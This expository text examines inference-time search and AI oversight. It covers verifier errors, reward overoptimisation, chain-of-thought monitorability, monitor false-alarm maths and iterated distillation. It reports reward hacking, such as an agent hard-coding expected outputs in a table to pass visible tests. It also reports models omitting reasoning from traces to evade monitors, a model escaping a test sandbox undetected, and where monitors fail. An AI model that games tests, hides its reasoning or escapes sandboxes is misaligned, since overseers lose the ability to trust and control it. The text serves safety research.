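Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on two sets of short programming problems. They used each benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models would have been less accurate with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was with one.

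They also calculated how many attempts a user should allow when errors do harm. A right program earned one point, a wrong program that passed lost some number of points, and finding nothing scored zero. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even though the calculation treated compute as free. With the same penalty, three attempts give the best expected score on the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, and 100 attempts give a worse one than not trying at all.

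That study used old models and short problems, so its exact limits will not carry over to current systems. The ceiling still applies to any model whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, because it follows from the arithmetic. A better model has a higher p on any given task, but people use better models for harder tasks, where p may again be low.

### Choosing the best of N by a learned score

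Many tasks have no pass-or-fail test, so developers often use best-of-N selection, in which a reward model scores N answers and the highest-scoring one is kept. Researchers measure the strength of this selection by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how likely each answer is after selection with how likely it was in a single attempt.

To calculate it, rank everything the model might write by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single attempt is equally likely to land at any rank u. The best of N lands at rank u with density N × u^(N−1), and the divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of that density over the selected answers:

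divergence = log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The last step holds because log u averages −1/N for the best of N. With N = 100, the divergence is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62, so selection makes a typical winning answer about 37 times as likely as before. With N = 10,000, it is 8.21, so taking a hundred times as many samples only slightly more than doubles the divergence. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. If a model always wrote the same answer, the divergence would be zero for any N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper limit when answers can repeat.

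The classic measurement of what this selection does to quality is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, selected answers with the small models, and checked the winners against the gold model. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

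gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the small reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the divergence. If the peak came at 100 samples, the whole gain would be gone at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks.

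For quality to fall, the errors in the scores must be worse among the highest-scoring answers than elsewhere, which is plausible because a reward model's training data contains few answers of that kind. Ordinary random error would reduce the benefit of selection without causing the fall. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. An answer that scores ten points above average is then, on average, five points better than average. Quality improves by only half as much as the score, but more selection still helps.

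Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare selection by score to an auction in which the winner tends to be a bidder who overestimated the prize. They prove that, for best-of-N and several related methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who finds a peak therefore doesn't need to look for another at stronger levels of selection.

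More recent experiments show how large the loss can be. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a model with three billion weights write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Generating far fewer answers would have given better accuracy with a fraction of the compute.

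The amount of data used to train the reward model limits how much selection it can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with newer models and up to 300,000 preference comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or the divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 11%. Their theoretical bounds also imply that making good use of 100 times as many candidates requires between 100 and 10,000 times as much preference data. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain, but both forms imply steeply diminishing returns.

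### When the search builds on its own candidates

The formula for accepted answers treats f as fixed, which is reasonable when every attempt starts from scratch. Many agents instead revise whichever candidate has scored best so far. If that candidate scored well because of a flaw in the check, later candidates exploit the same flaw, and the share of wrong answers that pass rises during the search.

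*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each individual feature, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. On one task, building a C compiler, a tree search produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, the agent used an existing compiler to work out the expected results for the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The search selected this version because it passed 97% of the visible tests, though it passed none of the hidden ones.

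Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. In several settings the gap widened in the later steps, especially among the worst runs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, because deliberate tricks like the table were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but failed in combination. Those failures may simply show that the task was too hard for the agent. Either way, someone relying on the visible tests gets a program that looks finished but does not work.

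Similar problems occur in mathematical search. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly uses language models to modify the highest-scoring programs so far. A user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) described a run in which AlphaEvolve raised its score by creating a new kind of list and redefining its length. Before each search began, a separate AI agent reviewed the experiment for known loopholes. It caught many, but new ones still commonly emerged during the runs.

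### A superhuman Go program and opponents trained to beat it

Go allows a cleaner measurement, because an opponent can deliberately look for a program's errors and the rules decide who has won. Wang and colleagues trained the opponent that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. They trained it against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later trained new opponents against versions of KataGo that had been trained to defend against such attacks (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

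| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | none | 100% |
| | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| Defended, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Defended, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Defended, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Every setting in the table that uses search is well above the level at which KataGo outplays the best humans. At 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many as 4,096, the original network took more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware and still lost almost three games in four. Each doubling of search was worth about 40 Elo points against this opponent. The results at one million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each, so the opponent's true win rate at 10 million could plausibly be from 58% to 84%.

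Search helped so little because the network misevaluated the positions that the search examined. In its losses, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the decisive loss. A deeper search can correct such an estimate if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, and KataGo did evaluate the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more.

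The defended versions suggest that training and search work better together, but each of their rows uses a different opponent, so comparing them does not measure progress. The 17.5% figure also comes from only 40 games. The defender in the last row almost always beat the earlier opponents it had trained against, but a new opponent trained with about a quarter as much compute won 42% of games. Another, trained with less than 5% as much compute as the defender, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, but did worse against deeper search. Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a favourable case for defence because the rules are exact and an attacker has a limited set of legal moves.

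### Remedies and their costs

With an exact checker (f = 0), every accepted answer is right however small p is, so extra attempts can only help. Proof assistants such as Lean come close to this in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a geometric problem, a second AI system proved that it works, and a third translated the proof into Lean. But somebody has to state the goal formally, and the checker cannot detect a statement that misses what its author meant. Stroebl and colleagues also point out that most fields have no exact checker.

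Several imperfect verifiers can do nearly as well if they make different mistakes. If two independent checks each pass 2% of wrong answers, only 0.04% of wrong answers pass both. On the task with p = 0.01, this raises the reliability of an accepted answer from 34% to 96%. But if half of the wrong answers that fool the first check also fool the second, reliability reaches only 50%. Checks built from similar models or similar data may well share mistakes. Each check also adds compute, and the search has to find again any right answers that the check rejects.

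In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), a second agent reads the code of every candidate that passes the main check. If it judges that the candidate exploits the scoring, the software removes that candidate from the pool used to create new ones. This stops one successful trick from spreading through the search, but it requires an extra agent run for every candidate that passes the main check.

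Adding more tests of the same kind is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues let the agents see tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Hidden tests remain useful for a final check, but once a search uses their results to choose between candidates, it can also favor candidates that pass because of flaws in those tests.

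Yu and colleagues reduced a candidate's score when it looked unlike the model's typical answers, because reward models are least reliable on such candidates. This takes about as much compute as scoring the answer a second time. With 512 samples, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the varied reasoning tasks. On the reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer did better still, at 22.1%, so using the reward model lowered accuracy there. A penalty of this kind also lowers the scores of correct but unusual answers, which may be the reason for searching so widely.

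Stopping early takes little compute, but the developer has to know where to stop. Khalaf and colleagues' method finds where true quality peaks, using a sample of answers with both the reward model's scores and a measure of true quality, which might come from people or from a model that costs more to run. The result applies to the tasks in the sample, and a stopping point that suits easy tasks misses the rare solutions that appear only after hundreds of attempts.

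Quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, limit selection in a different way. A quantiliser picks at random from the highest-scoring share q of options, weighted by how likely each one was to begin with, rather than always taking the top option. If q is 1%, for example, a system could write 10,000 answers and pick one at random from the 100 with the highest scores.

A quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction q of answers by score, makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was in a single attempt. If one ordinary answer in 100,000 would cause serious harm, then with q = 1% at most one selected answer in 1,000 would, however badly the score misjudges harmful answers. Best-of-100 has the same limit, because an answer can win only if it is among the 100. With more compute, taking the best of 10,000 raises the limit to 10,000 times, while the quantiliser's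 limit stays at 100 times and the additional samples only locate the top 1% more precisely.

That protection greatly reduces capability. Suppose the model writes a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts. With a perfect verifier, taking the best of 10,000 would return a correct solution 63% of the time, whereas the quantiliser would return one at most 1% of the time. Soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues tested, is a gentler compromise that favours higher-scoring answers without always taking the top one. A single setting controls how strongly it favours them. In their experiments, a well-chosen setting avoided the fall in quality, but finding that setting also required a measure of true quality.

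A quantiliser's guarantee also depends on the model's ordinary answers being mostly safe. If one in 100 of those answers is harmful in a way that raises its score, the top 1% could all be harmful.

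## What a monitor can read when the work is done at inference time

A model that reasons at length leaves a trace that a monitor can search for signs of harm before the model acts, whereas a verifier usually checks only the finished answer. For this reason, some safety researchers prefer ability that comes from written reasoning to ability that training builds into the weights. They argue that hard tasks need more sequential steps than one pass through the network allows, so the model has to write those steps down, where an overseer can read them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

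### Why hard tasks leave a written record

The fullest statement of the argument is by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It starts from the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer processes text in a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the results of the layer below. If the network has L layers and writes T tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of steps that each depend on the one before is about

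L × (T + 1)

A network with 100 layers and no trace can carry out a chain of at most 100 sequential steps. A longer prompt does not raise this limit, because the network processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. With a trace of 1,000 tokens, the chain can have about 100,000 steps, because each written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom for the next pass. Later passes can also use the network's internal results for earlier tokens, but those results only pass from lower layers to higher ones, so they cannot make the chain longer.

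Any longer chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text, which Korbak and colleagues compare to working memory. This channel is narrow, since one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits. An overseer with the full trace has everything that passed through the channel, although its meaning may be unclear. Korbak and colleagues expect people to understand most traces, because models learn human language in pre-training and tend to keep using words as people do. An agent's tool results also carry information between passes, so a monitor has to read those too.

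A model that cannot solve a task without written reasoning has to put some of its reasoning into text. On easier tasks it may write its reasoning out of habit, and that habit could change with training or when the model has a reason to hide something. Monitoring that relies on this habit can still catch bad behaviour, but a reasoning trace that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

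The usual training method, reinforcement learning on final answers, also helps keep traces informative. It does not score the trace, so it puts little direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look harmless. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their traces before exploiting a flaw in a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that longer traces were easier to monitor and that reading only actions and outputs worked far less well than reading the trace.

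The argument applies only to harm that takes a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms probably do, such as a model copying itself to outside computers undetected, but they leave the question open. As companies trust agents with more important work, a single easy action can do more damage. For example, an agent that controls a company's payments needs little reasoning to send money to the wrong account.

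### Smaller models that reason for longer

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument about agents in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), before developers had trained models to reason at length. An agent's scaffold can divide a task into parts that people understand and pass the results between them in plain language. Christiano considered a better agent built on a smaller model safer than an equally capable larger model, because more of the work happens where people can see it. Better agents can therefore be good for safety even though they make AI more capable.

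A commenter on the essay objected that developers would not keep the work divided into readable parts. The commenter expected them to train models end to end on complicated tasks, so that the weights would absorb the steps an agent had previously written out. This form of distillation would remove the advantage Christiano described without reducing capability.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI study behind the results on longer traces, made a comparison close to Christiano's and found that a small model with high reasoning effort could match the capability of a larger model with low effort. The small model was easier to monitor but used more total inference compute. This supports Christiano's claim for models that write a trace. However, the study compared OpenAI's own models on a particular set of tests, and it does not establish that every agent built from small models is easier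 to oversee.

The smaller model also produces more text to check. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of reasoning models, those with about a tenth of the training compute used about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score on graduate-level science questions. If that ratio held for other work, a monitor would have to read about 14 times as much for the same result. The company that runs the model pays for the extra tokens and monitoring, so it has a financial reason to choose the larger model.

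### What models can solve without writing

A model needs to write out its reasoning only when a task is too hard for it to do without writing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked how much models could do without written reasoning, along with related properties, in AISI's pre-release tests. They concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

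According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model tested reached about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate the problems' difficulty for people, not how long the models took.

The size of the jump is uncertain. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post that quotes Astra's system card at length, gives an earlier AISI estimate of about 30 minutes. AISI warned then that it had had little time for testing and that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. The post's own guess was that Astra's general ability would predict only 5 to 9 minutes. Outside researchers cannot repeat the measurement, because OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra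 with reasoning switched off. But even a true figure of 20 minutes would be more than three times the previous best.

Many dangerous tasks are still much longer than the 40-minute problems. AISI's simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, 30 times as long. The comparison is loose, since 40 minutes of hacking may need a very different amount of sequential reasoning from 40 minutes of competition mathematics. A long attack also consists of many shorter steps, and a model might reason through some of them without writing anything down but still need text to keep track of the whole plan.

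OpenAI has studied what raises no-trace ability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that it improves with some changes to the network's design and with lower perplexity in the base model, the model as it stands after pre-training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the correct next token)

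A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. One plausible reason for the link is that people often write down a conclusion without their reasoning, so a model has to do some of that reasoning internally to predict the text well.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that lower perplexity goes with higher no-trace ability, and called on all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their models. Base models with lower perplexity can differ from others in size, data and design too, so a correlation between models does not isolate the cause. The practical difficulty remains, because lower perplexity is exactly what pre-training aims for. A developer that trains a better base model should expect it to need less writing. More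 training compute therefore tends to reduce what a monitor can read, while more reasoning from the same weights tends to increase it.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of text

A change in network design can also increase the number of steps a model takes before it has to write anything. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique used in Astra improved its performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique, called recurrent depth, passes the network's internal results through some of the same layers more than once before the network produces a token, which increases L in the formula without adding weights. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the technique is commercially attractive because it can make a smaller and cheaper model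 perform better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the change at most doubles L, and with it the longest possible chain, whereas a trace of 1,000 tokens makes the chain about 1,000 times longer, so Astra would still have to write during long reasoning. Hashim reports that some researchers objected to the step however small it was, because they wanted a norm that no company gives up monitorability for performance.

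A more radical design would feed the network's internal results back to it as a vector, a long list of numbers, instead of a written token. A vector of 10,000 16-bit numbers can hold up to 160,000 bits, about 9,000 times as much as one token. Such a model could reason at length without writing any text, so the necessity argument would no longer apply to it. Monitors would have to interpret the vectors directly, and Korbak and colleagues judged that the available methods needed further breakthroughs before anyone could rely on them.

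Specialists disagree about whether developers will adopt this design. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 summary based partly on 25 expert interviews, lists this question among the main points of dispute. AISI found that existing oversight mostly works on today's systems but relies on properties that may not last. It also warned that some of these properties could be lost without anyone noticing, because developers do not routinely measure many of them.

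### Traces that do not show what matters

A trace can be readable and still leave out what determined the answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to a question, checking whether it changes the model's answer, and seeing whether a monitor can detect the hint's influence from the trace.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used such tests to see how reinforcement learning affects monitorability. They trained two small models on different kinds of task and scored the traces by

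monitorability = (share of influenced answers the monitor flags) × (share of other answers it clears)

A monitor that is right 80% of the time on each kind of answer scores 0.64. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing. The table's first column of figures shows the average change in this score from the starting model to the best result in the first 300 training steps, and the second shows the average further change after that.

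| Training tasks | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |

Monitorability rose early in training, even though it was not rewarded, and then mostly levelled off. The first column shows the best result from the early period, so it looks somewhat better than a typical snapshot would. The gains depended on the training tasks and had no consistent relation to how capable the models became. Xiong and colleagues attributed them mainly to more uniform answers and more attention to the prompt. They did not find that the models relied more on their written reasoning, so a rising score is poor evidence that this reasoning drives the answer.

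Monitorability was also lower on harder test questions. This seems to contradict the necessity argument, but a model can use a hint without much reasoning, so it doesn't need to write about the hint even when the question is hard. Tests of this kind mostly measure whether a model habitually writes down its reasoning, and they provide little evidence about harmful plans that the model could not carry out without working through them in text.

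A model's control over its trace also matters, because a model that can follow instructions about what to write and what to leave out may be able to omit revealing material. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* reported that models struggled to follow such instructions, especially in long traces, and that further training after pre-training reduced this ability. Astra is much better at it. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and Astra reached 60.9%, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase this control.

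凤凰网 reports that AISI found recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content but still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions in these tests, so the results show what they can do but not how often they do it in ordinary use.

Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol even when nobody asked it to hide anything. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths, even for a monitor that could read both the trace and the actions. Astra also tends to write shorter traces, which give a monitor less evidence. OpenAI attributes the drop to greater intelligence and denies that the new design or any direct training on the traces caused it. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues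 that this explanation is hard to believe because the drop was larger than earlier trends would suggest.

One experiment supports the necessity argument. OpenAI asked Astra to solve an unrelated mathematics problem alongside its main task without letting the monitor notice. Astra could solve the extra problems, but a monitor that read everything and knew to look for irrelevant mathematics detected the extra work every time. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence that the model can conceal reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

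That inference is too strong, because a monitor in real use does not know in advance what it is looking for, and mathematics is unusually easy to recognise. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that written reasoning can assist a harmful plan without revealing it, just as a conspirator could keep useful notes that would look innocent to the police. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on a hard task, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong.

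Developers can also make traces less informative by training on them. If a developer rewards short, polite or logically valid reasoning, the model may learn to write what earns the reward. Yet the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that scoring the steps of reasoning might improve safety enough to justify some loss of monitorability. This trade-off is hard to judge without a reliable measure of that loss.

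### What actions still reveal

When the trace reveals less, an overseer must rely more on the system's actions. AISI tested a monitor that read only actions while models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the sandbox with the weakest protections, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it did not refuse, according to 凤凰网. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

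The same monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex sequences of actions. Harder tasks therefore seem to leave evidence in a model's actions as well as in its reasoning, and a well-protected environment helps the monitor by forcing the model to take more steps. OpenAI also found that monitors that see only actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models. But actions reveal less about intentions than reasoning does, because a model that deliberately does badly on a test can behave the same way as one that lacks the ability.

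### Who has access to the trace

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can read the full trace, but its customers often can't. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a model-written summary instead of the full trace, and cited competitive advantage as one reason. A competitor could use full traces to train its own model.

A summary is much weaker evidence than the trace. When another model condenses a trace of 30,000 tokens into a summary of 300, it can easily drop a brief remark that would have alarmed a careful reader. A company that uses an agent through a service that shows only summaries can monitor the agent's actions on the company's own systems, but it has to trust the provider to monitor the reasoning. After an accident, an outside investigator can't read the trace unless the provider kept it and agrees to share it.

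Korbak and colleagues point out that users might report more problems if every reasoning trace were public, but that publication would also put pressure on developers to train the traces to look safe. They make no recommendation. Giving full traces to a small number of auditors under confidentiality would avoid most of that pressure, but it would not help customers who want to check their own agents.

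Anyone who runs a downloadable model can read its whole trace. That person also decides whether to use a monitor, so this access does not restrain a user who wants to do harm.

Even full access to the trace does not guarantee that anyone reads it in time. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests in July 2026, many people argued that better trace monitoring would have let OpenAI stop the models much sooner, according to Hashim.

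### The cost of reading many traces

Search multiplies the amount of text to monitor. Suppose a system makes 1,000 parallel attempts at a task and each trace is 20,000 tokens long. The traces total 20 million tokens, or about 15 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 1,000 hours to read them. Only an automated monitor can cover that volume, and the number of errors it makes grows with the number of traces.

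The pass@k formula also gives the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless traces. If the monitor wrongly flags a fraction a of harmless traces and its errors are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − a)^n.

| Attempts on the task | False-alarm rate of 0.1% per trace | False-alarm rate of 0.001% per trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 10% |

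A monitor that seems very accurate on single traces would thus interrupt most tasks that use 1,000 attempts. The operator can make it less sensitive, but it will then miss more harmful traces. For example, suppose the monitor's suspicion scores are normally distributed and harmful traces score four standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. With the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor catches 82% of harmful traces, but at 0.001% it catches only 40%.

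False alarms also far outnumber real ones when harm is rare. Suppose one trace in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful traces but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million traces, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take almost 1,700 hours.

The independence assumption overstates how often a task is interrupted, because attempts at the same task resemble one another. A security question full of suspicious-looking words may set off the monitor many times, while most other tasks never do. At the opposite extreme, if all the attempts at a task got the same verdict, only 0.1% of tasks would raise a false alarm, but each of those tasks would raise 1,000.

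The response to an alarm matters as much as how often alarms occur. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when rerunning the model takes little compute. A system with 1,000 attempts can discard a flagged one and lose a thousandth of its compute. The 63% figure is a serious problem only if each alarm stops the whole task or requires a person to respond.

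Missed cases accumulate in the same way, and discarding flagged attempts doesn't remove them. If 1% of attempts are harmful and the monitor misses a tenth of those, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 attempts will include at least one undetected harmful attempt. This may do no damage if the attempts only write text and the software uses a single result, because that result will probably be harmless unless the selection favours harmful attempts. If every attempt is an agent acting on real systems, a single missed attempt can do damage.

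### Monitors with more inference compute

A monitor is usually a language model too, so it can gain from reasoning for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* tested this with a weak monitor overseeing a strong agent. The monitor became more effective as its own inference compute increased, and each increase helped more when the monitor could read the agent's trace. The monitor also did better when the experimenters asked the agent follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies.

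A developer may not want to use its newest model to monitor itself, since both copies might share the same faults. If extra compute makes an older model a good enough monitor, the developer can use that model, which it has had longer to study. However, the study tested models from before Astra, and extra reading time cannot recover reasoning that the agent never wrote.

A monitor as large as the agent would about double the total compute if it read every trace once, even before any reasoning of its own, because reading a token takes roughly as much arithmetic as writing one. It would take less time than the agent did, because a network can read text in parallel but has to write it token by token.

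Using two monitors in sequence reduces the compute needed for monitoring. Suppose a small monitor reads every trace, uses 2% as much compute as the agent, and flags 5% of traces. A stronger monitor then examines only the flagged traces, using as much compute on each as the agent did. Together they add about 7% to the agent's compute. If the stronger monitor clears 98% of the harmless traces it receives, the overall false-alarm rate is 5% × 2% = 0.1%.

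Running the second monitor only on traces the first one flags saves compute but misses more harmful traces. If the first monitor flags 95% of harmful traces and the second confirms 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%. Giving the second monitor more compute cannot raise that figure above 95%, because it never receives the traces the first one missed. To exceed 95%, an operator has to use more compute on the first monitor, which reads every trace, so the compute needed grows with every additional attempt the system makes.

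## When the results of search are trained back into the model

Search uses compute every time it runs. A developer can avoid much of this repeated computation by recording the answers a search finds and training the model to give them directly. The improved model makes the next search stronger, and the developer can train on those results too. Ability that at first needed a lot of compute at inference becomes part of the weights, and the model can then use it with much less compute and possibly no written trace.

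### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and used no human games. Silver and colleagues trained it by repeating four steps:

1. The program plays games against itself, running a tree search before every move (1,600 visits per move in the first training run).
2. For each position, it stores π, the share of visits that each move received, and z, the final result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss).
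3. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's policy p moves closer to π and its value v moves closer to z.
4. The program starts again at step 1 with the new network.

Training reduces the quantity

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

where the sum runs over the moves a. In the earlier worked example of a chess search, the policy gave the capture a probability of 0.6, the developing move 0.3 and the pawn push 0.1. After five visits, the search had tried the capture twice and the developing move three times, so the training targets would be 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The middle term of the loss is 0.93 for the old policy and would fall to 0.67 if the network matched the targets exactly. The network would then prefer the developing move without any search, and the next search could use its visits to look further ahead.

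In his Forethought essay, Ord calls the search step amplification and the training step distillation. AlphaGo Zero used both steps, and in its first run it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had taken months to train, after 36 hours. A second run lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Without search, the final network was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which had run its search on 176 graphics processors two years earlier.

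Almost all the compute in such a training run is used for inference. If a game lasts about 200 moves, playing the 4.9 million games of the first run required using the network roughly 1.6 trillion times. The weight updates processed about 1.4 billion positions. Even if each of those positions took three times as much compute as using the network once during play, the updates accounted for less than 0.3% of the total.

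### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop for 9×9 Hex and called it expert iteration. The expert is a tree search that finds strong moves one position at a time. The apprentice is a network that learns from the expert's choices and applies what it learned to positions the expert never examined.

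The first expert used no network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. The apprentice learned from 100,000 of the expert's decisions, then from 300,000 more in positions from its own play. It then won 87 of 162 games against the expert, so one run of the network was about as good as the whole search.

Search guided by the apprentice beat the original expert in 97% of games, a gain of about 600 Elo. The guided search took twice as long, but doubling the number of simulations without the apprentice raised the win rate to only 56%, a gain of about 42 Elo, so the extra time accounts for very little of the difference.

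The trained model's strength also depends on what the developer records from the search. An apprentice trained on the share of search visits each move received was about 50 Elo stronger than one trained only on the chosen move, although both predicted the expert's choice about equally often. The visit shares show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so training can concentrate on the decisions where a mistake does more harm.

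Anthony and colleagues identify two limits on each round: how far the search improves on the network, and how much of that improvement the next network can learn. By the end of AlphaGo Zero's training, the bottleneck was distillation, the second of these. Search still added 2,130 Elo points, but further training no longer made the network meaningfully better at predicting the search's results.

### Christiano's safety hope

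Paul Christiano proposed a similar loop in 2017 as a way to keep increasingly capable AI systems under human oversight. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person replaces the game search. The person divides a hard question into parts, gives each part to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. Training then produces a faster model that imitates the person and the copies working together, and the person uses copies of that new model in the next round.

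The hope is that the overseer, a person helped by many copies of the previous model, remains more capable than the model being trained. If the first model is trustworthy, a team of its copies should be too. If distillation preserves trustworthiness, the same reasoning applies to every later model, including ones far more capable than any person.

Each step of this argument can fail. Some questions may not divide into parts that a person can combine, and a team of trustworthy members can still make bad decisions. Distillation may copy the team's answers in familiar cases but not the reasons for them. Even a small risk adds up over many rounds. If each round had an independent 2% chance of introducing a serious, unnoticed flaw, the chance of at least one after 20 rounds would be 33%. AlphaGo Zero could correct its estimates against the results of games, but there is no comparable result for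 checking answers about what people want.

### Chess without search

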